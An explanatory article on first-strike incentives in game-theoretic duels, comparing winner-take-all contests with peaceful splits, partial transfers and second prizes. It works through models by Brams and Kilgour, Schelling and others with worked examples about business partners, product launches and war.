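# First-Strike Incentives in Duels: Winner-Take-All Versus Sharing the Prize

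## What is a duel in game theory, and what can "sharing the prize" mean?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a duel is a game in which two players can each try to eliminate the other and must decide when, or whether, to try. *Duels (Optional)*, a section of the textbook *Game Theory: An Introduction*, gives the example of two companies fighting for control of a third, where a duellist's accuracy stands for a company's chance of success. In the simplest version, the survivor takes everything. But rivals often each hold something before any fight starts, and they could keep what they have without fighting, or fight and let the loser keep a part. "Sharing the prize" can refer to several such arrangements, which are easy to confuse.

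### Two partners with one attempt each

Suppose two partners, P and Q, merge their firms and agree to each own half of the merged firm. Each can try once to oust the other by calling a board vote, which may fail. *The Instability of Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) gives DaimlerChrysler and Citigroup as real examples. Both started as "mergers of equals", and in both one principal soon ousted the other.

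Suppose the whole business is worth 1. The partners have agreed on a peaceful split (a, 1 − a), the shares that P and Q keep if neither attacks. Here a is 0.5. The hit probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, p for P and q for Q, and both are 0.3 in this example. The contest is winner-take-all, so a partner who ousts the other owns the whole business and the loser owns nothing. If every attempt fails, each partner keeps half.

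A player's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Q calls a vote first and P, if still in the company, answers with another. With probability 0.3, P is ousted and gets 0. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, P survives, ousts Q and gets 1. With the remaining probability of 0.49, both votes fail and P still has 0.5. P's expected payoff is therefore 0.21 + 0.245 = 0.455. If P goes first and Q answers, P's expected payoff is 0.3 + 0.245 = 0.545.

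A first strike is an attack made before the rival has attacked, meant to disable it or take what it holds. The gap between the two figures, 0.09, is P's first-strike advantage. Both figures describe a fight, so a partner deciding whether to attack also needs the 0.5 that P keeps in peace.

Brams and Kilgour assume that players maximize their expected share. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a classroom activity sheet from 2003, warns that expected value may be of limited use when a single loss is a disaster. For example, a partner who dreaded losing the firm more than he wanted the other half of it would not behave quite as Brams and Kilgour's formulas predict.

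Once the payoffs are specified, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, two partners may be suing each other and both wish that neither had begun, yet each would lose by being the only one to stop.

The partners above play a one-shot game, in which each has one attempt and then the game ends. In a repeated game, players face the same choice every period for as long as both survive, so an attack puts a stream of future income at stake. Players usually value next year's money somewhat less than this year's.

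Duels can also be noisy or silent. In a noisy duel, each side knows at once when the other has fired, while in a silent duel, a side does not learn of a shot that missed. A failed board vote is a noisy shot because everyone on the board saw it. A partner fires a silent shot by quietly sounding out the big shareholders, getting no support and going back to work.

### When to fire, and whether to fire

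The oldest duels in the literature are timing duels. In the textbook version, each player has one bullet and an accuracy that rises from 0 at the start, when the players are farthest apart, to 1 at the end, when they are closest. A strategy is a time at which to shoot. Waiting improves a player's aim, but it also improves the rival's aim and risks letting the rival shoot first.

This work began at the RAND Corporation, a quasi-governmental US research institute. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, date the first extensive study of such "games of timing" to RAND in 1948 to 1952 and list David Blackwell, Lloyd Shapley and Richard Bellman among the main researchers. Blackwell, a statistician, spent three summers there between 1948 and 1950, according to MacTutor's *David Harold Blackwell*. In an interview reprinted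 in the classroom sheet, he recalled that the problem came up in conversation and that the group took about a day to work out the theory. He then came up with the silent gun himself. The research stayed close to military uses. Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently, and Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, let the duellists vary their rate of fire.

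Blackwell thought that one rule made the problem dramatic: "If you miss, you're required to continue advancing." How much that rule hurts a player who misses depends on whether the opponent hears the shot, as a small game from the classroom sheet shows. Two duellists can fire after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds, and a shot after i seconds hits with probability i/6. Player 1 plans to fire after three seconds and Player 2 after two. A win for Player 1 counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

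Player 2 hits with probability 2/6. If the guns are noisy and Player 2 misses, Player 1 hears the shot and waits until the sixth second, when a hit is certain. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore 4/6 − 2/6, or 1/3. If the guns are silent, Player 1 does not know that Player 2 has fired, so Player 1 fires after three seconds as planned and hits only half the time. The expected payoff is then (4/6 × 1/2) − 2/6, or 0. The plans and accuracies are the same in both cases, so hearing the miss raises Player 1's expected payoff by 1/3.

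In a timing duel, someone eventually fires, because the players cannot turn back and a player who still has a bullet at point-blank range is certain to hit and has no reason not to shoot. Garnaev (2000) explicitly rules out retreat in *Games of Timing*. The players therefore only have to choose the best moment to fire.

The partners P and Q, by contrast, do not become more likely to oust each other as the months go by, and nothing pushes them toward a last moment. We can call this a standing duel, in which accuracy is fixed and both players may hold their fire for good. Brams and Kilgour built their models of power-sharing agreements this way, with both civil wars and companies in mind. Fixed accuracy alone does not make a standing duel, because the players must also have the option of never shooting. *Stochastic Duels*, a paper on which weapon characteristics matter most, also gives each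 contestant a fixed kill probability, but there the two fire until one is dead, so the only question is who will probably win.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) made a similar distinction in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He described his own problem, surprise attack, as a relative of the RAND duel in which the players decide whether to shoot, and added that his was a nonzero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so no outcome can be better for both than any other. In a nonzero-sum game, the players can have a common interest in not fighting, even if they distrust each other completely.

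It is easy to misapply a result from one family of duel models to another. A timing duel's rule for the best moment to fire is not evidence that firing is better than peace, because the players in a timing duel cannot choose peace.

### Three kinds of sharing

In a peaceful split, P and Q keep shares a and 1 − a of the prize as long as neither attacks, and the question is whether either will attack. The split can be unequal and doesn't require a signed contract. Brams and Kilgour allow for a split that an outside power proposes or imposes, or one that the players merely expect.

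In a partial transfer, the winner of a fight takes only a fraction τ of the loser's share, and the loser keeps the rest. If two partners each hold half of a business and τ is 0.4, a successful attacker takes 0.2 of the business, leaving the partners with 0.7 and 0.3. The duel is winner-take-all when τ is 1, and the winner gains nothing when τ is 0. The most similar established models are probably the economic models of conflict developed by Jack Hirshleifer and others, in which one side tries to appropriate what another has produced. Brams and Kilgour cite those models as perhaps the most relevant to their own, although in their model the survivor takes everything.

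A second prize is a payment to the loser, or the later arrival, in a contest that always ends with a winner. For example, a city might give 0.7 of a building job to the better of two bidders and 0.3 to the runner-up. People confuse this with the partial transfer because the final shares are the same. But P and Q could have stayed at half each by doing nothing, while nothing the bidders do can prevent the contest from producing a winner and a loser.

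In Alpern and Howard's model, marksmen walk toward separate targets, and whoever hits from the greatest distance wins the prize. If all of them miss, each receives a "consolation prize". A player who misses while a rival hits gets nothing, so this payment is not a second prize, and conclusions about it do not carry over to payments for losers.

Whether sharing prevents a first strike therefore depends on the kind of sharing. Changing the peaceful split alters what each player gives up by attacking. Lowering τ reduces both the attacker's gain and the victim's loss, which might have opposite effects on behaviour. With a second prize, there is no peace to preserve, and the question is how early or how recklessly the rivals will try to win.

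### Greed and fear

A player can strike out of greed, expecting to gain more than from the peaceful split even if the rival would never attack. A player can also strike first out of fear, because they expect the rival to strike soon. This is called pre-emption, and even a player who prefers peace can do it.

Schelling illustrated fear with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot in self-defense because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling pointed out that business partners face a problem with the same logical form when each is tempted to abscond with the joint assets and suspects the other of the same temptation.

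He put numbers on it. In this table P's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Q attacks | Q holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| P attacks | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| P holds fire | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Greed gives neither player a reason to attack in this game, since a successful surprise attack brings 0.5 and peace brings 1. Joint peace is an equilibrium because a player who attacks alone drops from 1 to 0.5. Joint attack is also an equilibrium because a player who stops shooting alone falls from 0 to −0.5. If the reward for a lone attack rose above 1, greed would give each player a reason to attack even without fear of the other. Attacking would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and mutual reassurance would not help.

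To explain how fear could lead to an attack, Schelling assumed that a player might attack when he should not, because he is irrational, makes a mistake, or has real preferences that differ from the payoffs in the table. Suppose P has no such tendency, but Q has a probability x of attacking in this way. Holding fire gives P an expected payoff of (1 − x) − 0.5x. Attacking gives 0.5(1 − x), because P gains 0.5 against a peaceful Q and gets 0 if both attack. Holding fire is better when x is below 0.5 and worse when x is above it. At x = 0.2, for example, holding fire gives 0.7 and attacking gives 0.4, while at x = 0.8 they give −0.2 and 0.1. When x is above 0.5, even a Q who wants peace can see that P will attack. Q then gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by holding fire, so Q deliberately attacks too.

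In Schelling's first model, if both players know the basic chances of an irrational attack, they both strike when either chance is large enough to justify striking, and otherwise both hold fire. The result is the same when the players move in turn. Schelling had set out to find a spiral of suspicion, in which each side's worry adds to the other's until a small danger becomes a large one, but this model did not produce it.

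He did get a spiral by changing how the players respond. If the householder shoots from nerves instead of calculation, the burglar's nervousness makes him more nervous, which makes the burglar more nervous in turn. An imperfect warning system can cause the same spiral even when both players stay calm. A side that fears attack sets its system to catch more real attacks and so accepts more false alarms. A false alarm may lead it to launch its forces by mistake, which puts its rival in greater danger and gives the rival reason to make its own system more sensitive. This case seems more worrying because neither side has to panic or miscalculate.

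Whether the motive is greed or fear affects which remedies will work. Schelling imagined two somewhat distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault so that neither can empty it alone. If one cannot afford a padlock, he argued, the other should buy it for him. The buyer gives up a chance to steal, but his partner no longer has to fear him. That is worthwhile for someone who wants the business more than the contents of the vault, but a greedy partner would not buy the padlock because he would want to keep the chance to steal.

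## When should the first shot be fired if someone must fire?

In a timing duel, the players cannot hold fire forever. Each must decide how long to wait for a better shot, knowing that the rival is also waiting for one and may fire first.

### The moment when both players fire

Suppose two firms, P and Q, are developing the same product, and each can launch it once. The chance that a launch succeeds rises from 0 at time 0 to 1 at time 1. The duel is noisy, so if P launches and flops, Q can wait until time 1, when its launch cannot fail. The winner gets W and the loser gets L, a smaller prize that may be more than 0.

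Let p and q be the two hit probabilities at time t. If P launches first at that time, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses, so its expected payoff is pW + (1 − p)L. If Q launches first at that time, P loses with probability q and otherwise wins, which gives P an expected payoff of qL + (1 − q)W. P does not care who goes first when

pW + (1 − p)L = qL + (1 − q)W.

Subtracting L from both sides gives p(W − L) = (1 − q)(W − L). Since W is larger than L, dividing by W − L gives p + q = 1. Q's calculation leads to the same equation, so both players fire when their hit probabilities sum to 1.

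*Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a thesis that mainly follows the mathematician Samuel Karlin, uses a numerical example to show why neither player should fire earlier or later. Early on, P might hit with probability 1/5 and Q with probability 1/6. P would win 1/5 of the time by firing first but 5/6 of the time if Q fired first, so P wants Q to fire first. When the probabilities have risen to 1/2 and 3/10, P still prefers Q to fire first, because P's chance of winning is then 7/10 instead of 1/2. At 3/5 and 2/5, P wins 3/5 of the time whoever fires first. If P waits longer, Q can fire just before P does, with a better than 2/5 chance of hitting, and P's chance of winning drops below 3/5.

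W and L dropped out of the equation because each player can only win or lose. Whatever the prizes are, a player does best by maximizing the chance of winning. A second prize makes losing less painful, but equally so whether the player fired too early or waited too long, so it doesn't delay the shot. A dread of losing doesn't delay it either, since W and L can represent how much a player cares about each outcome instead of sums of money.

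Ha also works through a case in which P's accuracy is t and Q's is t², because Q is nearsighted and shoots badly until the players are close. They fire when t + t² = 1, which is at t = 0.618. With prizes of 100 and 0, P can expect 61.8 and Q 38.2. With prizes of 70 and 30, they can expect 54.7 and 45.3, but they still fire at 0.618. Q's poor eyesight does affect the timing, since two players who both had accuracy t would fire at 0.5. In this model, rewarding second place would not be enough to slow a race to deploy a technology.

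### Charging whoever fires first

One possible change is a penalty c for whoever fires first, whether or not the shot hits. The author calculated the results in this subsection, and they do not come from a published paper.

P's expected payoff from firing first is now pW + (1 − p)L − c, and its payoff when Q fires first is the same as before. Setting the two equal and dividing by W − L gives

p + q = 1 + c/(W − L).

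The prizes now matter, because the penalty has to be compared with what the players are fighting over. With accuracies t and t², the times are:

| Winner's and loser's prizes | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.618 | 0.66 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.618 | 0.72 |

A penalty of 10 for firing first is a tenth of the gap between prizes of 100 and 0 but a quarter of the gap between prizes of 70 and 30. A second prize can therefore delay the first shot if there is such a penalty. If the penalty shrank in proportion to the gap, the second prize would again have no effect.

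Suppose that the prizes are 100 and 0 and that only Q has to pay the penalty. Q is now unwilling to fire before 0.66. P would have fired at 0.618 for fear of Q's shot, but can now keep improving its aim and fire just before 0.66. The delay is as long as when both players face the penalty, but P now always gets the first shot, and its chance of winning rises from about 62% to 66%. A rule that binds only one rival can therefore delay the attack while helping the other rival.

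### When the players have different things at stake

The derivation assumed that both players face the same prizes. Positselskaya (2007), in *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions*, dropped that assumption. In her model, each player has its own gain A from winning and its own loss B from the rival's success, and one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

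With one bullet each, they still fire when their hit probabilities sum to 1. Positselskaya also proved that this timing gives each player, to within an arbitrarily small amount, the highest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the rival does. To apply the rule, a player needs to know how well both sides shoot but not what either stands to gain or lose, which is useful because players often have only a vague idea of what the rival wants. The firing times also don't depend on the stakes in *Noisy Fighter-Bomber Duel* (Positselskaya, 2009), where one side fires continuously and the other has a limited number of separate shots.

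If both players fire at the same instant, both may hit or both may miss, and the duel no longer has just two outcomes. Positselskaya avoided this by having each player pick a random moment within a very short interval that begins at the calculated time. Simultaneous shots then have probability zero, and neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by using a different strategy.

Her formula also covers players with several bullets. When both players have accuracy t at time t, the first shot comes at time 1/2 if each has one bullet, at 1/3 if one has two and the other has one, and at 1/4 if each has two. A miss does less harm to a player who can shoot again, so the shooting starts earlier. With two bullets against one, the player with two wins 2/3 of the time.

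Unequal gains and losses affect whether the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Every outcome of a zero-sum duel is Pareto-optimal. Positselskaya found that her equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal if the players don't fire at the same moment and the product of their gains is at least as large as the product of their losses. It is not Pareto-optimal if each player's loss is at least as large as its gain and at least one player's loss is larger.

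For example, suppose both players have accuracy t, gain 1 by winning and lose 3 by losing. If one fires at 0.5 and the other then waits, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If both fire together at 0.5, each has a 0.25 chance of winning alone and a 0.25 chance of losing alone. Otherwise, both hit or both miss, and either result counts as 0 in the model. Each player's expected payoff is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which is better for both.

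This improvement depends heavily on the scoring. Her model counts a double hit as 0, as if nothing had happened. If each player instead counted it as an ordinary loss of 3, firing together would be worth −1.25, and they would do better to fire separately. Counting a double hit as a loss seems more realistic for rivals who can destroy each other.

### Misjudging the rival's aim

The rule requires each player to know how accurate the other is. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, looked at what happens when players guess wrong. They imagined an 18th-century duel in which each player's chance of hitting is their accuracy number divided by the distance. At distances shorter than that number, a hit is certain. If both numbers are 10, the players should fire at a distance of 20, where each hits half the time.

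Now suppose that Q thinks P's number is 15. Q expects the hit probabilities to sum to 1 at a distance of 25 and fires there, but hits only 40% of the time (10/25). P wins the other 60% of duels without doing anything differently. In general, the player who overestimates the rival by more fires first, from too far away. Aldous and Bruss conclude that P would like Q to overestimate P's ability.

A reputation for strength helps a duellist here, although one might naturally expect him to hide his strength to catch his rival off guard. It helps only because a premature shot leaves Q defenceless. If Q could fire again, provoking an early attack would be far riskier. Aldous and Bruss also assume that the players treat their guesses as true, so Q never suspects that P might be bluffing.

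Other researchers have studied different kinds of ignorance. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, one duellist can see the other from the start, while the second spots the first only at some random distance, and the first doesn't know when this happens. Teraoka analysed duels in which a player does not know whether the rival's gun is loaded, or whether it is silent or noisy.

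### Silent guns

In a silent duel, a player never learns that it is safe to wait until time 1, and an opponent can exploit any predictable firing time. Suppose both players have accuracy t at time t and P always fires at 0.5. Ha points out that Q can then fire just before P. Q hits about half the time, P wins about a quarter of the time, and both miss the rest of the time. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a double miss as 0, P's expected payoff is about −1/4.

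P can solve this problem by choosing the firing time at random, from a distribution that leaves Q unable to gain by picking one moment over another. To find this distribution, Ha lets f(t) be the probability density of P's firing at time t. The duel is symmetric, so neither player can have an edge, and P's expected payoff should be 0 against a shot by Q at any time u in the period when players fire. Writing out that payoff and differentiating twice with respect to u gives 2u·r′(u) + 4r(u) = 0, where r(t) = t·f(t). The solution r(u) is a constant divided by u², so f(t) is the same constant divided by t³. Since P's payoff must be 0 and the probabilities must add up to 1, the constant is 1/4 and the earliest shot comes at time 1/3.

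Each player picks a random time to fire between t = 1/3 and t = 1, with density 1/(4t³). If Q fires at 1/3 or later, P's expected payoff is 0. If Q fires at an earlier time u, P's expected payoff is (1 − 3u)/2, which is 0.2 when u = 0.2, so firing before 1/3 hurts Q.

The density of firing times is highest at 1/3 and falls steeply afterwards. A player fires before 0.5 in five cases out of eight, but a few very late shots raise the average firing time to 0.5, which is when the players would fire if the guns were noisy. Each player misses half the time, so both miss in a quarter of silent duels. In a noisy duel under the same rules, both players can survive only if they fire simultaneously.

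How close the players are when the duel begins also matters. Ha considers duellists who can only start firing once their accuracy has reached some level b. If b is at most 1/3, nothing changes, because they would not have fired sooner. If b is 0.4, each fires immediately with probability 0.625 and otherwise waits until their accuracy is at least 0.5. Once b reaches 1/2, both fire immediately. Rivals who first meet at close range may therefore not wait at all.

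With two players, Alpern and Howard's game of marksmen is equivalent to the silent duel, except that the consolation prize for a double miss can vary. Let the winner's prize be 1 and the consolation prize k. In the classic duel k is 1/2, as if the players shared the prize after a double miss. Their theorem gives the following results for two players:

| Consolation prize k | Accuracy at the earliest shot | Chance that a player misses | Chance that both miss |
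|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% | 48% |

A larger consolation prize makes the players fire earlier and less accurately in the hope of winning outright, because they lose less by missing when the rival may miss too. Alpern and Howard suggest reading the model as a research tournament in which each entrant secretly picks a problem and whoever solves the hardest one wins. Firing early then corresponds to attempting a harder problem. A sponsor who pays everyone when all the entrants fail will get more ambitious attempts and more failures.

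By the same theorem, a true second prize alone does not delay the shot in a silent duel either, but making a double miss as bad as losing does (again, this is the author's own arithmetic). Each player can now win, lose or share in a double miss, and the timing depends on how the payoff after a double miss compares with W and L. With prizes of 100 and 0, and 50 each after a double miss, that payoff lies halfway between winning and losing. If the prizes change to 70 and 30 and the double-miss payoff stays at 50, it is still halfway, so the players fire exactly as before. If they got only 30 each after a double miss, they would behave as if k were 0 and wait longer.

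The first shots come earlier when there are more rivals. When n equally skilled marksmen share the prize if all of them miss, Alpern and Howard's solution puts the earliest shots at an accuracy of 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two players, 1/5 for four and 1/7 for six. With four players, each misses 63% of the time. For players of unequal skill, Presman and Sonin (2006), in *The existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium point in an m-player game*, proved that a silent duel with one bullet each has exactly one equilibrium under natural assumptions about accuracy, and showed how to construct it. Duels with more bullets are harder to solve. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, found that textbooks either stated without proof that a solution exists or treated only one or two bullets, and he had to go back to Rodrigo Restrepo's paper for the general solution.

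### Why the players cannot agree to hold fire

In the duel with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, each player expects −1 from firing by the rule. Both would prefer that neither ever fired, which would give each of them 0. Why can't they agree to that?

Suppose each player would keep an amount S, less than W, if nobody fired. At time 1, a player who still has a bullet can fire, hit for certain and collect W. If firing carries no penalty, this beats S however close S is to W, so neither player can trust the other to hold fire at the last moment. Each therefore wants to fire slightly before time 1 to avoid being hit, but the other can foresee this and fire slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier time, back to the moment when the two players' hit probabilities sum to 1. Before that moment, a player who fired would win less often than one who let the rival fire first.

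In this kind of duel, peace fails if W exceeds S by even a little, so a limit on what the winner takes cannot preserve peace unless it removes the gain altogether.

The argument requires both a certain hit and no penalty for firing. Suppose the prizes are 100 and 0, both players have accuracy t, and each keeps 50 if nobody fires. A penalty of 50 for firing first reduces the payoff from a certain hit to 50, so a player who expects the rival to hold fire no longer gains by attacking. Peace is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. If each player expects the other to attack, they will still fire when their hit probabilities sum to 1.5, which happens at t = 0.75, and each will then expect only 25. As in Schelling's game, the penalty removes greed as a motive for attacking, but not fear. A penalty above 100 would also remove fear, because even a certain hit would leave the attacker worse off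 than the victim.

The argument starts from a last moment at which an attack is sure to succeed, and without certainty there is no such moment. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) describes a standing duel played turn by turn, and in some of its equilibria both players cooperate by not shooting.

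## Will two rivals keep a peaceful split when the winner takes everything?

In a timing duel, every truce breaks down because the players can look ahead to a last moment when a shot cannot miss. P and Q, the partners who can each call a vote to oust the other, face no such moment because their votes succeed 30% of the time whenever they hold them. Brams and Kilgour found that this kind of duel, called a standing duel, is no easier to keep peaceful. In the first two of their three models, no split of the prize gives both players a reason to hold fire, however badly they shoot.

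### One round of fire

Model I generalizes the partners' one-shot game to any shares a and 1 − a and any hit probabilities p and q. If both players survive, each keeps the agreed share, even if shots were fired.

If Q would never shoot, even after being attacked, P could shoot and win everything with probability p and otherwise keep a, for an expected payoff of p + a(1 − p). This is always more than a, so only the prospect of return fire can restrain P. Q will return fire if it survives, because P has used its shot and Q can only gain by shooting.

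With return fire, P's expected payoff from firing first is

p + a(1 − p)(1 − q),

and its expected payoff when Q fires first is

p(1 − q) + a(1 − p)(1 − q).

The difference, pq, is P's first-strike advantage. It is also the probability that both shots would hit if both players got to fire. The firing order matters only in that case, because whoever fires first wins.

P prefers peace to firing first if a is at least p + a(1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

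p ≤ aq / (1 − a + aq).

Q prefers peace if 1 − a is at least q + (1 − a)(1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

p ≥ aq / ((1 − a)(1 − q)).

Both conditions can hold only if the lower limit on p is no greater than the upper limit. The two limits are fractions with the same numerator, so (1 − a)(1 − q) would have to be at least as large as 1 − a + aq. But (1 − a)(1 − q) is smaller than 1 − a, and 1 − a + aq is larger than 1 − a, so the conditions never hold together and at least one player always gains by attacking.

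P's and Q's payoffs from firing first add up to p + q + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1 + pq. A peaceful split divides a prize worth only 1, so it cannot give both players as much as they expect from striking first. The extra pq appears because each player, when working out its payoff from firing first, counts the case in which both shots would hit as its own win.

### An equal split and a lopsided one

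When two partners each own half the business and hit with probability 0.3, firing first yields 0.545 and letting the other fire first yields 0.455. Peace yields 0.5, so both have a greedy reason to attack, worth 0.045. Removing it would require giving each partner at least 0.3/0.51, or about 59% of the business, which they cannot both have.

A less accurate shooter might prefer peace. If Q's hit probability stays at 0.3 and the split is equal, P does better by holding fire when P's hit probability, p, is about 0.23 or less. But Q then gains even more by attacking, because P's return fire is less dangerous.

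Now suppose that P owns 0.9 of the business, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5. P would much rather keep its share than fire first, which would give it 0.615. But Q has only 0.1 to lose and can expect 0.535 from firing first, so P cannot count on keeping 0.9. If P expects Q to attack, it has a reason to pre-empt, because it would get 0.615 from striking first and only 0.465 from letting Q do so.

P's threat to strike first doesn't deter Q either. Even if P shoots first, Q can expect 0.385, nearly four times its peaceful share.

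P might offer Q a larger share, but Q would need about 0.77 before it preferred peace. That would leave P with 0.23, less than the roughly 0.38 it would get by firing first, so no split would make both partners prefer peace.

Brams and Kilgour point out that this reasoning works even if the players don't know p, q or a. P can reason that if Q is content with the split, P must be the one who gains by attacking, and that if Q is not content, P would do better to fire first.

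### Can either player get in ahead?

From this, Brams and Kilgour conclude that both players will race to strike first. They call this an "anti-golden rule", by which each player does to the other what it expects the other to do to it, but does it first.

The formulas do not quite prove that there will be a race, because a player who expects an attack but cannot fire first has no reason to hurry. Suppose Q is about to fire and P can at best fire at the same instant. P then wins only if it hits and Q misses, so its expected payoff is p(1 − q) + a(1 − p)(1 − q). P would get the same payoff by waiting for Q's shot and firing back if it survived.

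This table gives the equal partners' payoffs if they decide at the same time, with P's payoff first in each cell. A player who holds fire still fires back if they survive an attack.

| | Q fires | Q holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| P fires | 0.455, 0.455 | 0.545, 0.455 |
| P holds fire | 0.455, 0.545 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Peace is not an equilibrium, because either player gains 0.045 by attacking while the other holds fire. Both players attacking is an equilibrium, and so is Q attacking while P only responds. The formulas show that at least one player will attack, so the peaceful split will not hold.

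A race arises only if a player who hurries has some chance of shooting first. In their model in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explicitly assume that if both sides attack, each is equally likely to be faster and so gain the first-strike advantage. On that assumption, P's expected payoff from joining the race is the average of 0.545 and 0.455, or 0.5, compared with 0.455 from waiting. Even if P had only a one-in-ten chance of shooting first, hurrying would add 0.009 to its expected payoff.

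Spite could also start a race. A partner who expects to be out of the firm might want the other out too, which can happen only if both fire at once. Brams and Kilgour considered this motive but left it out of the model because other people would rather lose to an old partner than see a newcomer take over.

Whether one rival can strike before the other can respond depends on the setting. A gunman can do it by drawing faster, but a business partner may have no way to do it if the company's rules require notice of any vote to oust a principal and let the other principal put a rival motion to the same meeting. If the board decides both motions at once and can pass both, an attack always meets a simultaneous reply. Either equal partner would then get 0.455 by attacking and 0.5 by keeping the peace, so peace would be an equilibrium.

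Brams and Kilgour (2007), in *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, reached a similar result for a fight that continues until at least one player is eliminated, with a single prize at the end. If the players fire in turn and the fighting does no damage, no split is stable. If they fire simultaneously, some split is stable whatever their hit probabilities. For example, when both probabilities are 0.3, a split is stable if P's share is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Simultaneous shots can eliminate both players and leave the prize to nobody, which makes fighting less attractive than when they fire in turn.

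### Does it help to play again?

In Model II, the players repeat the game every period, and the prize becomes an income of 1 a year. They value next year's income at a fraction r of this year's, so r is close to 1 for patient players. Peace is worth a + ar + ar² + … = a/(1 − r) to P.

Suppose instead that P fires first every year and Q always fires back. Let m = (1 − p)(1 − q) be the chance that both survive a year. P's expected payoff E then satisfies

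E = p/(1 − r) + m(a + rE).

P is indifferent between peace and war when E = a/(1 − r). Then a + rE also equals a/(1 − r), so every term in the equation contains the factor 1/(1 − r). Cancelling it leaves a = p + ma, the break-even condition from Model I. Q's condition is unchanged for the same reason, so the two conditions still never hold together. Caring more about the future makes both peace and owning the whole business more valuable.

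The size of the gain does depend on r. These are the figures for the equal partners:

| Value of next year's income (r) | Peace | Firing first every year | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.81 | 16% |

Patience makes the attack more tempting, if anything. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each gain by cheating in any one round, but patient players can sustain cooperation by punishing cheats later. In Model II, however, a successful attack removes the player who would have done the punishing, and the winner keeps the proceeds for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue similarly in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that a peaceful settlement means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage over one's opponent, so war can be the better choice in the long run even when settling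 is better in the short run.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth but prefer peace to an open gunfight. He argued that repeated encounters cannot make them cooperate, however much they care about the future, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

But an inaccurate shot often leaves the victim alive, and Model II excludes some ways the survivor could respond. Brams and Kilgour look only for equilibria in stationary strategies, where a player's choice depends on the present situation and not on what happened before. This rules out tit-for-tat, in which a player answers each attack with one of its own and then forgives. It also rules out keeping the peace until somebody breaks it and then fighting forever.

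They defend the restriction by testing a harsher threat than tit-for-tat, in which any attack starts a duel where the players take turns firing until one is gone. They argue that if this threat cannot keep the peace, tit-for-tat cannot either. In their calculation, however, the original attacker also gets the first shot in every later year.

A harsher threat is that after any attack, both partners will fire at the same moment every year, so that the attacker has the advantage of surprise only once. Brams and Kilgour do not test this threat, but we can work out its effect from their formulas. With equal shares, r = 0.9 and hit probabilities of 0.2, peace is worth 5 to each partner. A surprise attack followed by years of simultaneous fire is worth about 4.93 to the attacker, so neither partner gains by attacking. The threat is also credible, because a partner gains nothing by holding back once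 the other is going to fire every year.

With hit probabilities of 0.3, the surprise attack is worth about 5.10 and the peace fails again. At this value of r, peace between equal partners fails once their hit probability exceeds about 0.25. Fearon's pessimism about repetition is therefore justified when the first shot is fairly likely to succeed, but it is less convincing for poor marksmen who can't keep the initiative after the surprise attack.

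### When attacking costs something

Models I and II predict that no peaceful split will last. Yet Brams and Kilgour mention Belgium and Switzerland, which have held together despite their language differences, and the father, son and grandson who shared responsibilities at IBM. They think such successes are probably the exception, but these models don't allow for exceptions, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong in these cases.

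The assumption that firing uses no resources looks the most doubtful. In *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that attacking does use up resources in most economic models. Suppose that whichever equal partner calls the first vote has to spend 0.05 of the prize on lawyers. With hit probabilities of 0.3, attacking now gives 0.495 and peace gives 0.5, so peace becomes an equilibrium. A partner who expects an attack will still strike first if possible, because 0.495 is more than the 0.455 that comes from being attacked first. The first vote would have to cost more than 0.09 to remove that incentive as well.

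Less accurate players can gain very little by attacking. If both hit probabilities are 0.1, an attack on a peaceful equal partner gains only 0.005, or half a percent of the business. Peace always fails under the assumptions of Model I, but the gain from attacking can be so small that almost any expense would reverse this result.

To include costs, we again add up what the two players expect from striking first. If the total is more than 1, no split can hold. Let g be how much higher P's chance of winning is when it attacks than when it defends. In Fearon's model, an attack costs P and Q the amounts c and d. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), fighting destroys a fraction D of the prize.

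| Model | Sum of the payoffs from striking first | No split can hold if |
|---|---|---|
| Brams and Kilgour, Model I | 1 + pq | always |
| Fearon | 1 + g − (c + d) | g > c + d |
| Powell | (1 + g)(1 − D) | g(1 − D) > D |

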